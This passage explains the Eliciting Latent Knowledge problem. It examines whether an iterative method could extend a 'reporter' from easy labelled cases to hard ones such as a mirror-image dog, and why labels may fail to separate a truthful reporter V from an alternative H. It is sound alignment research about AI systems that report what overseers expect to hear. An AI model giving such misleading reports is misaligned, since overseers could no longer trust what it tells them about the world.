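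Such a method would be an automated ontology identifier. Researchers could add the new "yes" cases to the easy ones, train again, and combine the new reporter with the old one. Neither reporter ever gives a false "yes", so the combination doesn't either. If a suitable predictor is always available and the process runs to its limit, the resulting reporter is right about everything.

That seems too good to be true. Suppose the question is whether a dog is healthy after surgery, and a robot could turn the dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs would work, but it would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To treat the two cases differently, the reporter needs information about what people value in dogs and in diamonds. Even if it declines to answer about the dog, it has to distinguish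 this change, which matters, from simply turning the dog around, which doesn't. But the training answers were about ordinary facts, so it is unclear where that information came from.

The argument is informal, and there are several replies. One is that if the easy answers and the method's assumptions don't settle the mirror-image case, answers derived from them won't either, however many times the process is repeated. Another is that the process might improve forever without reaching any hard cases. For example, a reporter might judge whether essays are about astrology, with essays of up to 100,000 characters as its easy cases. Each round could extend it to essays with one more blank space at the end. It would meet both guarantees every time and never learn to judge a difficult essay.

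Perfect safety is also unrealistic. If each round had a 99.9% chance of adding no false "yes", the chance of completing 1,000 rounds without one would be about 37%.

A more practical reply is to let the reporter answer "unclear" about the mirror-image dog, and the owner could reject any plan that led to such an answer. Like the "narrow" answers that Christiano and colleagues wanted, this avoids many disputes about how to extend a concept. But the reporter still has to detect that the case is unclear, which could be hard because a mirror-image dog looks much like any other dog.

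The most convincing reply is that the predictor has also learned from far more data than the labels, and may well have learned that a mirror-image dog would starve and that its owner would be upset. The labels then only have to pick out the right concept from those the predictor already has, and a few labels can narrow a long list quickly. Wentworth and Lorell infer from how fast babies learn words that babies must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings beforehand.

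However, labels help only if they distinguish between the candidates. "All the dog's organs work normally" and "the dog will do well" are either both true or both false for almost every dog a vet has examined. Labels would likewise leave both H and V on the list, so the method would have to choose between them on some other basis, such as which was simpler to read from the predictor.
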